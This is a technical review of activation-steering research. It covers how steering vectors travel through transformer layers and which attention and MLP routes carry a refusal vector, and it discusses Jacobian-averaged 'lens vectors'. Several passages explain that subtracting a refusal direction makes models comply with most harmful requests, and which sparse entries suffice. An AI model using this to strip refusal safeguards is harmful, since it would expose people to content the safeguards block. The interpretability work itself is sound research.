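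In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) had derived the same result for the constants that some models add to their values, and they also worked out what happens for keys and queries. Adding a constant c to every key changes each dot product from q·kⱼ to q·kⱼ + q·c. The extra term is the same for all positions, so the softmax cancels it. Adding c to the query gives q·kⱼ + c·kⱼ, where the extra term differs between positions and changes the scores. Namazifar et al. checked this in RoBERTa-large, an older text-classification model, by replacing its learned constants with random numbers. On a sentiment task, accuracy stayed at 96.4% with random key constants but fell to 70.1% with random query constants and 49.1% with random value constants.

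The cancellation for keys is not exact in Qwen or Llama. These models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so a constant in the keys becomes a term that varies with distance. They do not rotate values, so the rotation does not affect the result for the value path.

Normalization is a bigger problem, because ordinary steering adds the vector before it. Activations differ between positions, so normalization turns the same vector into a different change δⱼ at each one. The head then writes an extra W_O Σⱼ aⱼ W_V δⱼ, which does depend on the attention scores aⱼ. Suppose the vector adds 4 to the value at one position but only 1 at another, where the activation is four times as long. A head with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on these positions transmits 3.7, and a head with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 transmits 1.3.

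Sinii and colleagues call leaving out normalization a strong assumption. The assumption also affects their projection tests, because their formula adds the vector to the input after normalization. The value projection that restored the full result in Qwen therefore received the vector at its trained length rather than the length it would have in ordinary steering. Freezing the attention scores during a normal steered run, as researchers have done for refusal vectors in middle layers, avoids this problem.

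### How the shift from an early vector travels

Testing every route is impractical for vectors further from the output, so Sinii and colleagues measured the shift that a vector causes at each later layer. The shift is the steered activation minus the ordinary one. They first compared the shifts for different inputs by cosine similarity. At the layer where the vector is added, the shift is the vector itself, so the cosine is 1. One layer later, the average cosine was at least 0.8 in Qwen, and it stayed at about 0.3 or higher up to the output. In Llama, the lowest values were 0.74 one layer later and 0.24 overall. Two random directions in a space with as many dimensions as Qwen's would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

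An average cosine of 0.3 means that roughly 30% of the shift's squared length is common to all inputs, while the rest depends on the text. Part of the common component may be the original vector, still present in the residual stream, so the similarity does not prove that later layers respond to the vector uniformly.

These shifts were then compared with the vectors trained at later layers. The shift from Qwen's layer 12 had a cosine of 0.56 with the vector trained at layer 13, 0.16 with the one at layer 17 and 0.10 with the one at layer 19. For the shift from layer 0, the cosine never exceeded 0.33 and had fallen to 0.02 by layer 24. Most shifts soon become nearly orthogonal to the later vectors, whereas the cosines would stay high if later layers gradually turned an early vector into the ones trained there.

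Even so, vectors inserted at every layer except the last shifted Qwen's final state in similar directions on average, with pairwise cosines of at least 0.75. The last layer's vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with those average shifts. Training a vector at the last layer therefore does not reproduce the average change that earlier vectors cause. A likely reason is that the earlier vectors also cause changes that depend on the text, which averaging hides and a constant vector cannot reproduce.

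If the shift from one vector reached a later layer as a copy of that layer's vector, using both would be like applying the later vector twice. In Qwen, the shift from layer 25 overlaps considerably with the vector at layer 26 (cosine 0.48), and the pair scored only 20.7%, although each vector alone scored about 38%. The shift from layer 14 hardly overlaps with the vector at layer 25 (0.05), and that pair scored 43.1%, as good as using vectors at all layers. But overlap is not always harmful. For layers 12 and 13 the cosine is 0.56, and the pair still scored 37.3%, about a point below the better vector alone. In Llama, most pairs brought no improvement.

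More than one direction can work at the same layer, which weakens near-orthogonality as evidence that two vectors have different functions. Sinii and colleagues trained three mutually orthogonal vectors at layers 14 and 15, and accuracy fell with each additional one. Cai and colleagues found a much smaller loss when they steered 16 layers at once in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On science questions, their first set of vectors scored 67.5%, and the eighth set, orthogonal to the previous seven at every layer, scored 62.0%. The shift that an early vector produces at a later layer could therefore be orthogonal to the vector trained there and still work. Adding the average shift directly at the later layer and measuring accuracy would help show whether it does.

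Other vectors more clearly keep their function across layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B whose direction steers about as strongly when added at earlier layers. Such a vector may work without being transformed into another one, because it can stay in the residual stream until layer 28 and beyond.

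## Refusal vectors through attention and MLPs

Researchers usually steer in the middle of a model, where a vector has many more routes to the output than in the last two layers. Cheng and colleagues traced these routes for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Refusal is a convenient test behavior because one vector can switch it on or off, and refusals are fairly easy to recognize.

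Their main vector is the difference between a model's mean activations on 128 harmful prompts and on 128 harmless ones, taken at a single layer. They apply it at every token position in both the prompt and the response. Adding it makes the models refuse at least 97% of harmless requests, when they normally answer almost all of them. Subtracting it makes them comply with 80% to 85% of harmful requests, when they normally refuse almost all of them.

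### Attribution patching on steered text

Attribution patching estimates how much each connection in a network contributes to a change in the output. Because the residual stream is a sum, each layer's input contains a separate contribution from every earlier head and MLP. Cheng and colleagues treat each contribution as an edge from the component that writes it to the component that reads it. Queries, keys and values count as separate inputs, so each edge into attention ends at one of the three.

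The usual version of the method looks at one predicted token, but steering changes a whole response, so the researchers adapted the procedure:

1. They generate a response with steering, always taking the most likely token, and keep the cases in which steering flipped the behavior.
2. They feed this fixed response through the model with and without the vector. Both runs receive identical tokens, so any difference in their activations comes from the vector.
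3. At each position in the response, they compare the steered run's top token y with the unsteered run's top token y\*. If the two agree, they skip the position.
4. At the remaining positions, they compute m = logit(y) − logit(y\*) and estimate how much m would rise if a single edge in the unsteered run took its steered value.
5. They average the estimates for each edge over all positions and responses.

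They also do the reverse, starting from unsteered responses and measuring which edges restore the ordinary prediction.

Testing every edge with its own run would take too long, so step 4 uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect. It multiplies the change in the edge's activity by the slope of m with respect to the input that the edge enters. An estimate based on the slope at one point can be badly wrong. Suppose a neuron subtracts 1 from its input and then applies a ReLU, and the vector raises that input from 0 to 2. The neuron's output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at the starting point is 0, so the estimate would be 0. Cheng and colleagues therefore average the slope over ten steering strengths between zero and the full α. In this example, the slope is 0 at five of them and 1 at the other five, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the change of 2 gives the correct answer of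 1.

A circuit is a set of high-ranking edges that connects the steering layer to the output. To test one, the researchers steer the model but hold every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value. Faithfulness is the share of the steering effect that survives:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here C is the circuit, M is the whole steered model, and ∅ is the model with no steered edges. If m is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is (4.5 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)), or 0.85. The text is fixed during this test, so a wrong token at one position cannot affect later ones. A faithfulness of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that 85% of freely generated responses would change.

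### Small circuits, shared between vectors

About a tenth of the edges after the steering layer recover 85% of the effect. The table also shows the destinations of each circuit's strongest edges (the top 100 in Gemma, 1,000 in Llama and 1,500 in Qwen).

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges after the steering layer | 8,790 | 124,441 | 195,865 |
| Edges needed for 85% faithfulness | 900 (10%) | 13,500 (11%) | 16,100 (8%) |
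| All edges that enter queries or keys | 69% | 78% | 81% |
| Strongest edges that enter queries or keys | 0% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Strongest edges that enter values | 16% | 32% | 24% |
| Strongest edges that enter MLPs | 50% | 53% | 56% |
| Strongest edges that enter the unembedding | 34% | 8% | 14% |

Queries and keys receive most of the edges in each model but few of the strong ones. Only 24% of the strongest edges in Gemma, 10% in Llama and 8% in Qwen start from the steering vector. The rest carry changes that heads and MLPs have already made in response to it. These counts don't measure the edges' combined strength, but they suggest that later heads and MLPs reprocess much of the effect of a vector from the middle of the model.

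Cheng and colleagues also trained two more refusal vectors for each of Gemma and Llama, at the same layers. One training method makes responses with the desired behavior more likely, and the other favors them over responses without it. The three vectors in each model point in fairly different directions, with pairwise cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits share about 90% of their edges, measured as a fraction of the smaller circuit. A circuit found with one vector also recovers most of the effect of another, while random circuits twice the size recover less than 10%.

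Vectors can differ this much and still work alike if later layers respond to only a few of their components. The vectors (1, 0, 3) and (1, 3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.10, but a layer that reads only the first entry gets the same value from both. This may also explain why the reasoning vectors worked at one layer even though they were orthogonal to each other.

The three refusal vectors are not fully independent, because some of the training responses for the learned vectors came from a model steered with the mean difference. Some edges might also rank highly for almost any vector added at that layer. Comparing the circuits with one for an unrelated behavior would show how much of the overlap is specific to refusal, which a comparison with random circuits cannot do. The study used one layer per model, so it does not show whether vectors added at different depths share a circuit.

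### Blocking attention scores, values and MLP inputs

The strongest edges suggest that attention scores contribute little. Cheng and colleagues checked this on freely generated text by blocking four routes in turn, using the mean difference.

In two of the tests, they used the freezing procedure from the first section, once on the attention scores and once on the values. The other two tests were narrower. In one, they subtracted the normalized vector from the input to every value projection, so heads still received any changes that earlier layers had made in response to the vector. In the other, they subtracted the vector from the input to every MLP.

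The table shows the loss in steering performance, averaged over adding the vector on harmless prompts and subtracting it on harmful ones. The loss is in percentage points of the share of responses that comply.

| Blocked route | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores frozen | 4.5% | 13.0% | 9.0% | 8.83% |
| Value path frozen | 65.5% | 78.0% | 48.5% | 64.00% |
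| Direct input to values removed | 47.5% | 62.0% | 31.5% | 47.00% |
| Direct input to MLPs removed | 26.0% | 63.0% | 46.5% | 45.17% |

With nothing frozen, steering changes the share of responses that comply by about 89 percentage points on average. Freezing the attention scores therefore removes about a tenth of the effect, and freezing the value path removes more than two thirds. These losses don't add up to the total effect because the routes overlap. For example, an MLP's output depends on the output of earlier attention heads.

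Cheng and colleagues point out that removing the direct input to values hurts more than removing the direct input to MLPs, but the averages differ by less than two points and the order is clear only in Gemma. In Llama the two losses are nearly equal, and in Qwen the MLP input matters more. The MLP test also leaves the indirect inputs in place, so it probably understates how much MLPs contribute. The researchers did not look inside the MLPs, which they list as a limitation.

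Another weakness is that the frozen scores come from an unsteered model reading text that steering has already produced. Once a response begins with an apology, even an unsteered model may attend to words that lead it to continue the refusal. The test therefore blocks the vector's influence on attention within each forward pass, but not the influence of earlier steered words. Restricting the test to the first few tokens would reduce this problem.

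### The steering value vector

The value path matters most in these tests, so the next step is to find out what it writes. The previous section showed that a vector added at every position makes each head contribute a constant if normalization is left out, but Cheng and colleagues include normalization.

Let hⱼ be the activation at position j, s the steering vector and γ the learned scales of RMSNorm, which multiply a vector entry by entry (written ⊙). After steering, the head reads

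cⱼ γ ⊙ (hⱼ + αs), with cⱼ = 1 / RMS(hⱼ + αs)

where RMS is the root mean square of the entries. For a query at position i, the head weights these inputs by its attention scores aᵢⱼ and multiplies them by its value and output matrices. Its output is

W_O W_V Σⱼ aᵢⱼ cⱼ (γ ⊙ hⱼ) + α (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ cⱼ) W_O W_V (γ ⊙ s)

The last factor, W_O W_V (γ ⊙ s), is the steering value vector of that head, and it depends only on the weights and s. Its coefficient varies with the text but is positive for any positive α, so the head always writes this component in the same direction. Gemma applies another normalization after attention, which adds a second set of learned scales but doesn't change the argument.

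The first term in the head's output also differs from its value in an unsteered run, even if the attention scores stay the same, because the vector changes cⱼ. So the steering value vector describes the new content a head adds, but not the whole change in its output.

A steering value vector can be readable with the logit lens even when the raw steering vector is not. Suppose the unembedding uses only the second entry of the residual stream, and the raw vector s is (1, 0). The lens shows no favored token for s. If a head's matrices turn s into the steering value vector (0, 3), the lens shows a token whose logit rises by 3.

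In Gemma, the lens gives mostly unrelated strings for the vector trained to make refusals more likely. But the steering value vector of one head in layer 16 gives "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", and the one for a head in layer 22 gives "integrity" and "honesty". Llama's mean difference vector is also hard to read, but the steering value vector of one of its heads gives "forbidden", "prohibited" and "cannot". Qwen's raw vector is already readable, with "illegal" and "unethical" near the top of its list.

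These word lists are weaker evidence than the ablations. The researchers selected the words from each head's top 20, which also include code fragments and unrelated words. The sum of all the steering value vectors for Gemma's trained vector has "#" as its top token. Sending random vectors through the same heads would show how often suitable words appear by chance.

One head in Gemma's layer 17 works against steering. Its importance score is strongly negative, and its steering value vector yields no coherent words, but reversing the vector's sign yields words about harm. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this head removes the concept that other heads add. They suggest this may be due to superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so writing a concept through one head can force another to write its opposite. Algebraically, this part of the opposition is built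 into the weights. The head would write the same direction even if the others wrote nothing, so it need not be responding to them.

### Why attention scores may matter little

The attention equations suggest some reasons why the loss is small when the scores are frozen. The argument in this subsection is analysis that Cheng and colleagues did not test.

As the previous section showed, the same shift added to every key cancels in the softmax, while a shift δq added to every query does not. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, prove that the query shift changes the ratio between the scores of two positions j and m by a factor of

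exp(δq·(kⱼ − kₘ) / √d)

where kⱼ and kₘ are the keys at those positions and d is the number of entries in each.

Even the shift in the queries may have little effect on attention. It has no effect if the keys all have the same dot product with δq, and only a small effect if the head already puts most of its attention on one position. If a head attends to two positions whose scaled dot products differ by 5, it gives them 99.3% and 0.7% of its attention. Reducing the difference by 1 lowers the larger share only to 98.2%. If the head's attention were evenly split, changing the difference by 1 would produce shares of 73% and 27%.

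Another reason is that steering is applied at every position. The amount of the steering value vector that a head writes then depends on its scores only through the factors cⱼ. If those factors are similar, moving attention hardly changes that amount. This may explain more of the result than the cancellation, which leaves the shift in the queries unchanged.

The cancellation for keys isn't exact either. Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys in these models, breaks it, and Torop and colleagues leave this encoding out of their proof. Unequal activation norms also break it. Suppose a head splits its attention evenly between two positions, and the shift adds 2 to the scaled dot product at one but only 0.5 at the other, where the activation is four times as long. The head then gives 82% of its attention to the position with the shorter activation. The first token of a prompt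 is an extreme case, because its activation can have such a large norm that its key hardly moves while all the others do.

Cheng and colleagues also note that each term the vector adds to the dot products has rank one, meaning it is the product of one number per query and one number per key. Ignoring rotary encoding, the vector itself can therefore add only a few fixed patterns over positions, whose size and sign depend on the query. It cannot directly make each query attend to a different position, although its effects could lead to such changes in later layers.

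This assumes that the vector is present at every position. If a researcher steers only the generated tokens, the shift enters some keys but not others and no longer cancels, so the scores also determine how much of the vector a head picks up. Suppose a head gives the steered tokens 20% of its attention, and the key shift adds 1 to each of their scaled dot products. Their share rises to 40%, so the head writes twice as much of the steering value vector if the normalization factors are equal. Freezing the scores would halve that amount. The 8.83% figure therefore shouldn't be expected to hold for partial steering. Repeating the experiment with the vector added only to the response would be a simple test.

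*Steering Where to Listen* (2026) describes a possible example in models that process audio. Its vector is the difference between activations for an instruction to focus on the meaningful part of a recording and activations for an instruction to focus on all of it. Adding this vector to the residual stream at each generation step redirects the model's attention over time. This fits the argument about partial steering, but attention could also shift because the instruction is about where to attend.

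### Steering that does work through attention scores

Torop and colleagues added mean differences to the queries or values inside attention heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, query steering worked better on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, raising accuracy from 72.0% to 84.4%, compared with 79.0% for value steering. Value steering worked better when the model had to write its own answers, raising the share that were both true and informative from 46.1% to 83.1%, compared with 65.8% for query steering. A multiple-choice prompt already contains the right answer, so query steering can help by moving attention toward it, while an open question contains less to select from.

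Queries could also be steered three to eight times as strongly as values before the text degraded. This may help explain the refusal result. Torop and colleagues prove that adding a mean difference to the normalized input of attention is equivalent to steering the queries and values of all its heads at the same strength. That strength must stay low enough for the values not to degrade the text, and at that level the queries shift only a little. Ordinary steering adds the vector before normalization, so the equivalence is only approximate, but the same limit probably applies.

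Changes in attention scores may contribute more to steering's side effects than to the behavior it is meant to produce. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found that in prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 typically receive 80% of a head's attention. Query steering moves attention away from those tokens. In one example, a steered model's output wrongly stated that a math problem didn't give the price of a pizza. Across the steering tasks, average accuracy on grade-school math fell from 75.2% to 22.5%.

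They then removed from the steering vectors the components that shift attention from important tokens to other tokens, in the 20% of heads most prone to such shifts. Math accuracy recovered to 66.6%, and the steering score for corrigibility fell only from 3.22 to 3.19 on a four-point scale. Removing all the main directions in which keys differ largely eliminated the steering. Query steering can act only through the attention scores, so that loss is weak evidence about vectors in the residual stream. But the math result suggests a useful extension of the refusal experiment, which is to measure performance on unrelated tasks as well as the refusal rate. If freezing the scores reduces a refusal vector's effect by only a tenth, it might also prevent some of the damage to those tasks.

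*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) maps a model's attention over a grid while an optimizer adjusts the model's queries toward a short, safe or long path. Attention shifts between cells during the optimization, but the maps alone can't show that this shift produces the new path.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reports a causal test in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. In its language task, a letter passes from person to person, and the model must say who holds it after a given number of transfers. Ouro-2.6B answered none of 256 eight-step questions correctly without steering and 251 with it. When the researchers copied only the steered attention patterns of 16 selected heads into an unsteered run, the model answered 248 correctly. It answered none correctly when they copied only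 the values, or when they put unsteered patterns into the steered run.

This is almost the opposite of the refusal result, but both the task and the intervention are different. To follow a chain of transfers, the model must find a particular sentence, which differs from question to question, whereas refusal requires much the same response to every prompt. Wu and colleagues also steer with a learned linear map, whose effect on each activation depends on the activation itself. The map can therefore shift each query differently, which a fixed vector cannot do directly. In smaller models trained to walk through graphs, copying the patterns reproduced only part of the effect, raising accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, compared with 99.7% for full steering.

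Another line of work starts with the attention heads that produce a behavior without steering. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) take pairs of contrasting long responses, such as verse and prose, rank heads by how much they contribute to the contrast, and steer only the highest-ranked ones. In three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, steering at most 5% of the heads had success rates of at least 80% for refusal, sycophancy and verse, except when inducing refusal in one model. Steering a head's output bypasses that head's attention scores, so these results fit the view that changing what heads write can be enough to change behavior, although attention scores in later layers may still respond.

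When steering a small set of heads works, steering other sets may work too. For some models and tasks, steering every head worked equally well, and steering even a random 3% of heads could be enough to reduce sycophancy. That study tested refusal and two other behaviors. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, and they acknowledge that some of their findings may be unique to it.

### How many entries of the vector matter

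Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on the whole vector. They used the same gradients to estimate how strongly each entry influences the steered prediction per unit of its size, then set the entries with the lowest estimates to zero. Most of the effect remained after they zeroed about 85% of the entries in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen.

A large entry can matter little, because later layers may be insensitive to it. Keeping only the largest entries preserved most of Gemma's performance up to about 80% sparsity, compared with about 40% when entries were removed at random. When gradients were used to choose which 84% of the entries to remove, Gemma's mean difference still made the model refuse more than 99% of harmless requests, compared with only 12.5% when the same number were removed at random.

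Cheng and colleagues see the tolerance for random removal as a sign that many entries carry the same signal, but the vector may also have been stronger than necessary. Removing 40% of the entries at random leaves, on average, about 60% of the vector's first-order effect, which may be enough to flip a response. Comparing each sparse vector with a scaled-down copy of the full vector would help distinguish between these explanations.

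Changing fewer entries didn't reduce the harm to Gemma's predictions on general text. Its perplexity was 12.8 without steering, 17.6 with the full mean difference vector and 20.1 with 84% of that vector's entries removed. At every level of sparsity, the three methods' vectors shared more of their remaining entries than chance would predict, so the methods agree on some important entries even though the full vectors have low cosine similarity.

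*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (ICML 2026) examines the upstream components, which help build the refusal direction. Across four models, steering 28% to 48% of these components kept 88% to 101% of the full effect, while steering only the others mostly failed to cause refusal. Attention layers supplied most of the signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless content. MLP contributions were more spread out and sometimes worked against refusal.

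That study found that effective steering was concentrated in about 50% of the residual stream's dimensions, while Cheng and colleagues kept 4% to 15%. The models and selection methods differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. The ICML study also found that the largest outputs of individual components do not fall in the same dimensions as the refusal direction. The direction's sparse pattern appears only when many components' contributions are added together.

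## Which directions reach the output, measured by averaged Jacobians

Cheng and colleagues traced the circuit behind one behavior, refusal. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, studies more generally how a small push along any given direction affects the output, averaged over many texts. The work was done on Claude models with a tool called the Jacobian lens.

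### From a small push to a change in the logits

Take the activation h at layer ℓ and position t, and the final-layer activation at a position t′ that is the same or later. The Jacobian between them is the matrix

K = ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Adding a very small vector δ at the first point changes the activation at the second by about Kδ. When t′ = t, K is the identity matrix plus a second matrix. The identity gives the direct effect, in which δ passes unchanged along the residual stream, and the second matrix gives the reprocessed effect. When t′ is later than t, attention must carry the change to another position, so the whole effect is reprocessed.

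K differs from one prompt to the next. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, over source positions and over the target positions that follow:

J = average of K over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

An activation is read by multiplying it by the averaged Jacobian, J, then applying the final normalization and the unembedding. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix.

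The same matrix also supplies steering directions. Leave out the final normalization, and let w be the row of the unembedding matrix for some token. The small vector δ changes that token's average logit by

w · (Jδ) = (Jᵀw) · δ

The vector v = Jᵀw is the token's lens vector. It is a readout, because its dot product with an activation is the token's score. It is also a candidate steering vector, because of all small additions of the same length, the one along v raises the token's average logit the most. This follows because the dot product of two vectors of fixed length is largest when they point in the same direction.

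The toy model from the first section shows the difference from the logit lens. Its stream has two entries, which are the logits of A and B, and its single neuron adds to B when the first entry exceeds 1. When the neuron is active, raising the first entry by a small ε raises A by ε and B by 2ε. When it is inactive, only A rises. If the neuron is active in half of contexts, B rises by ε on average. The lens vector for B is therefore (1, 1), whereas the logit lens gives (0, 1) because it leaves out the neuron's effect.

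### Injecting, swapping and removing lens vectors

A lens vector is built so that adding it should make its word more likely on average. Testing whether the model also uses the vector for other purposes is therefore more informative.

In the injection test, the researchers tell Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone may have planted a thought in its activations and ask it to name any thought it detects. When they add the lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message, the model doesn't say "lightning" until the point in its reply where the question calls for an answer. The vector makes the concept available without making the model say the word at every position.

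In a swap, the researchers express part of the activation as a combination of two lens vectors, v₁ and v₂, with coefficients c₁ and c₂, and exchange the coefficients. A line of algebra shows how close this is to ordinary steering:

h ← h + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

The direction v₂ − v₁ is fixed, and the strength depends on how much more the activation contains of the first concept than of the second. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the activation changes the answer to 6, although neither animal's name appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 such two-step questions, the matching new answer ranked first after a swap in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

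Another comparison is more relevant to steering because it starts from mean differences. To get a vector for a concept, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model's response to a request to talk about it, then subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They approximated this vector by a sum of 16 lens vectors with nonnegative weights. They call the set of all such sparse sums the J-space. The sum captured only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They then did swaps with the sum and with the remainder, scaled to the same size. For two-step questions, they split a similar mean difference using 25 lens vectors, which captured 10% to 15% of its variance.

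| Direction of the swap | Naming an item the model has thought of | Answering a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the mean difference inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their ordinary values | 0% | 6% |

The first column counts trials in which the new item entered the model's top five outputs, and the second counts trials in which the new answer came first. In the last row, the researchers stopped later layers from rewriting the concept in lens coordinates. This removed most of the remainder's effect, so the remainder had worked mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. On these tasks, most of a mean difference has very little effect by itself.

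One replacement can also redirect several computations. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the model ranked the correct new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. The swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials on country facts, but it succeeded in none of the 48 on number relations at normal strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept's lens vector was only weakly present before the swap.

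Swapping a lens vector changes some behaviors but not others. One test on eight passages replaced the lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language, for example Spanish with French. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The model evidently uses another representation of the language for writing.

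Removing lens vectors produces a similar split between tasks. The researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over the widest range of layers they tried, accuracy fell to nearly zero on two-step questions but hardly fell on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions.

A lens vector's role can also change with depth. In 63 tests, the model read a sentence that implied a concept, such as France, and was told to name either that concept or a different one. Removing the concept's lens vector in late layers made the model less likely to say the word under both instructions. Removing it in earlier layers hardly affected how often the model named the concept when told to, but when told to name a different one, it said the implied concept about five times as often. The model had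 apparently been using the early representation to avoid the word. Subtracting a concept vector at too early a layer could therefore make the model more likely to mention the concept.

The interventions in these experiments are heavier than those in most steering. The swaps act at every token position, and the France swap also acts over a band of layers, so the percentages don't predict what one fixed vector would do at a single layer.

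### Where these directions work and what reads them

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of depth. Lens vectors behave as described from about 38% to about 92% of depth. In earlier layers the readouts are mostly noise, and in later layers they mainly give the next token. Within the range, about 25 lens vectors are active above chance at a typical position, and together they account for at most 10% of the activation's variance.

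The start of the band could be an artifact of the lens, since the earliest layers are furthest from the output. One experiment located this boundary without the lens. The researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of depth, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold proportion. Something in the model therefore changes at that depth, though early layers may still hold usable content that the lens cannot detect.

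The weights may explain why lens vectors have such wide effects. When single directions were fed into the next layer's MLP, lens vectors inside the band produced outputs about ten times as long as random directions did. The directions written by individual neurons in the preceding layer got no such boost. Lens vectors also align with the input weights of an unusually large share of neurons.

Part of this result follows from the definition of a lens vector, Jᵀw. J already includes the next MLP, so directions that this MLP amplifies will tend to appear in lens vectors. Sparse autoencoder features are a somewhat more independent check because they are trained without the Jacobian. The features that aligned best with a few lens vectors were also the ones the MLP amplified most. The gain is only approximate, because in ordinary use the MLP also receives the rest of the activation.

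In attention, the connections to the value and output matrices are stronger than those to queries and keys. This agrees with the refusal experiments, in which freezing the attention scores had little effect. Gurnee and colleagues also computed a version of J with the attention scores held fixed, and its vectors sometimes had a larger causal effect than the originals.

A small group of heads seems to specialize in copying lens vectors from one position to later ones. Switching off the 1% of heads that copy most strongly reduced the rate at which the model named an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. Switching off the copying heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

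### Why one vector can change many behaviors

Together, these results suggest an explanation for coherent steering. If many later heads and MLPs read a concept from the same direction, adding that direction changes the input to all of them, and each processes the new concept as it normally would. In the China swap, later layers could retrieve Beijing, Chinese or Asia depending on the question, so the swap itself did not need to contain those answers.

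*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, explains why training might produce such shared directions. When a model processes the name Michael Jordan, it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts before it is clear which of them the text will require. A common format is efficient because many earlier computations may produce "basketball" and many later ones may use it. The review also suggests why this format would align with output words. Each training example reinforces a somewhat arbitrary direction, but if all these directions point slightly toward the word's output direction, that shared component accumulates over many updates while the rest cancels out.

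A similar account could explain why the three refusal vectors share a circuit, if the components they have in common lie along widely read directions. None of these studies tested this. A direct test would be to split each refusal vector into lens and non-lens parts and steer with each part separately.

### Growth and consistency

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) work out which directions remain after the Jacobians are averaged. They start from Lyapunov theory, which describes how small disturbances grow or shrink in a changing system, and treat depth as time and token position as space. If a disturbance of length 1 has length s after T layers, its finite-time Lyapunov exponent is log(s)/T.

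In GPT-2-XL, the residual stream grows by 4.5% per layer, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.044. A disturbance that quadruples over 36 layers has a smaller exponent, 0.039, so it makes up a smaller share of the stream than it did at the start.

Ostrow and colleagues define three quantities for a direction v of length 1. The lag is the number of tokens between the source and the target, and G is the Jacobian averaged over lags within one context.

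- Growth: a = average of ‖Kv‖ over contexts and lags
- Consistency across positions: ρ_τ = (average of ‖Gv‖ over contexts) / a
- Consistency across contexts: ρ_c = ‖Jv‖ / (average of ‖Gv‖ over contexts)

Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. When the three are multiplied, the denominators cancel, which leaves

‖Jv‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

The left side is the lens gain, the length of the average change that a unit push along v causes in the final layer.

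The table shows four directions in a made-up model with two equally common contexts. Each pair of numbers gives the response at the next two positions. Every response lies along one fixed output direction, so a minus sign means the response points the opposite way.

| Direction | Context 1 | Context 2 | Growth | Across positions | Across contexts | Lens gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
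| Reversed by context | 10, 10 | −10, −10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 8, −2 | −1, −1 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The second direction has five times the effect of the first in any single context, but its average effect is zero. A researcher who added it on a balanced set of prompts and looked only at the mean would see no steering, even though every output had changed. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of an instruction such as "today is opposite day", which could reverse a direction's effect.

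A direction with a large gain can still be inconsistent across contexts. Suppose context 1 makes up 70% of the prompts. The average response to the second direction is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, twice the gain of the steady direction, but the second direction still pushes 30% of the prompts the wrong way. Judging whether a vector will work reliably therefore requires checking its consistency across contexts as well as its gain.

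None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by the lens can explain almost none of the activation variance, or almost all of it. In their example, one direction has a steady effect on the output and the other has an effect whose sign depends on the context, so averaging the Jacobians leaves only the steady effect. If the activations have variance 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second, the selected direction explains 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of the variance. Exchanging the two variances raises this to 99% without changing any Jacobian. The J-space's share of at most 10% of the variance is therefore compatible with a large causal role, but it is not evidence for one.

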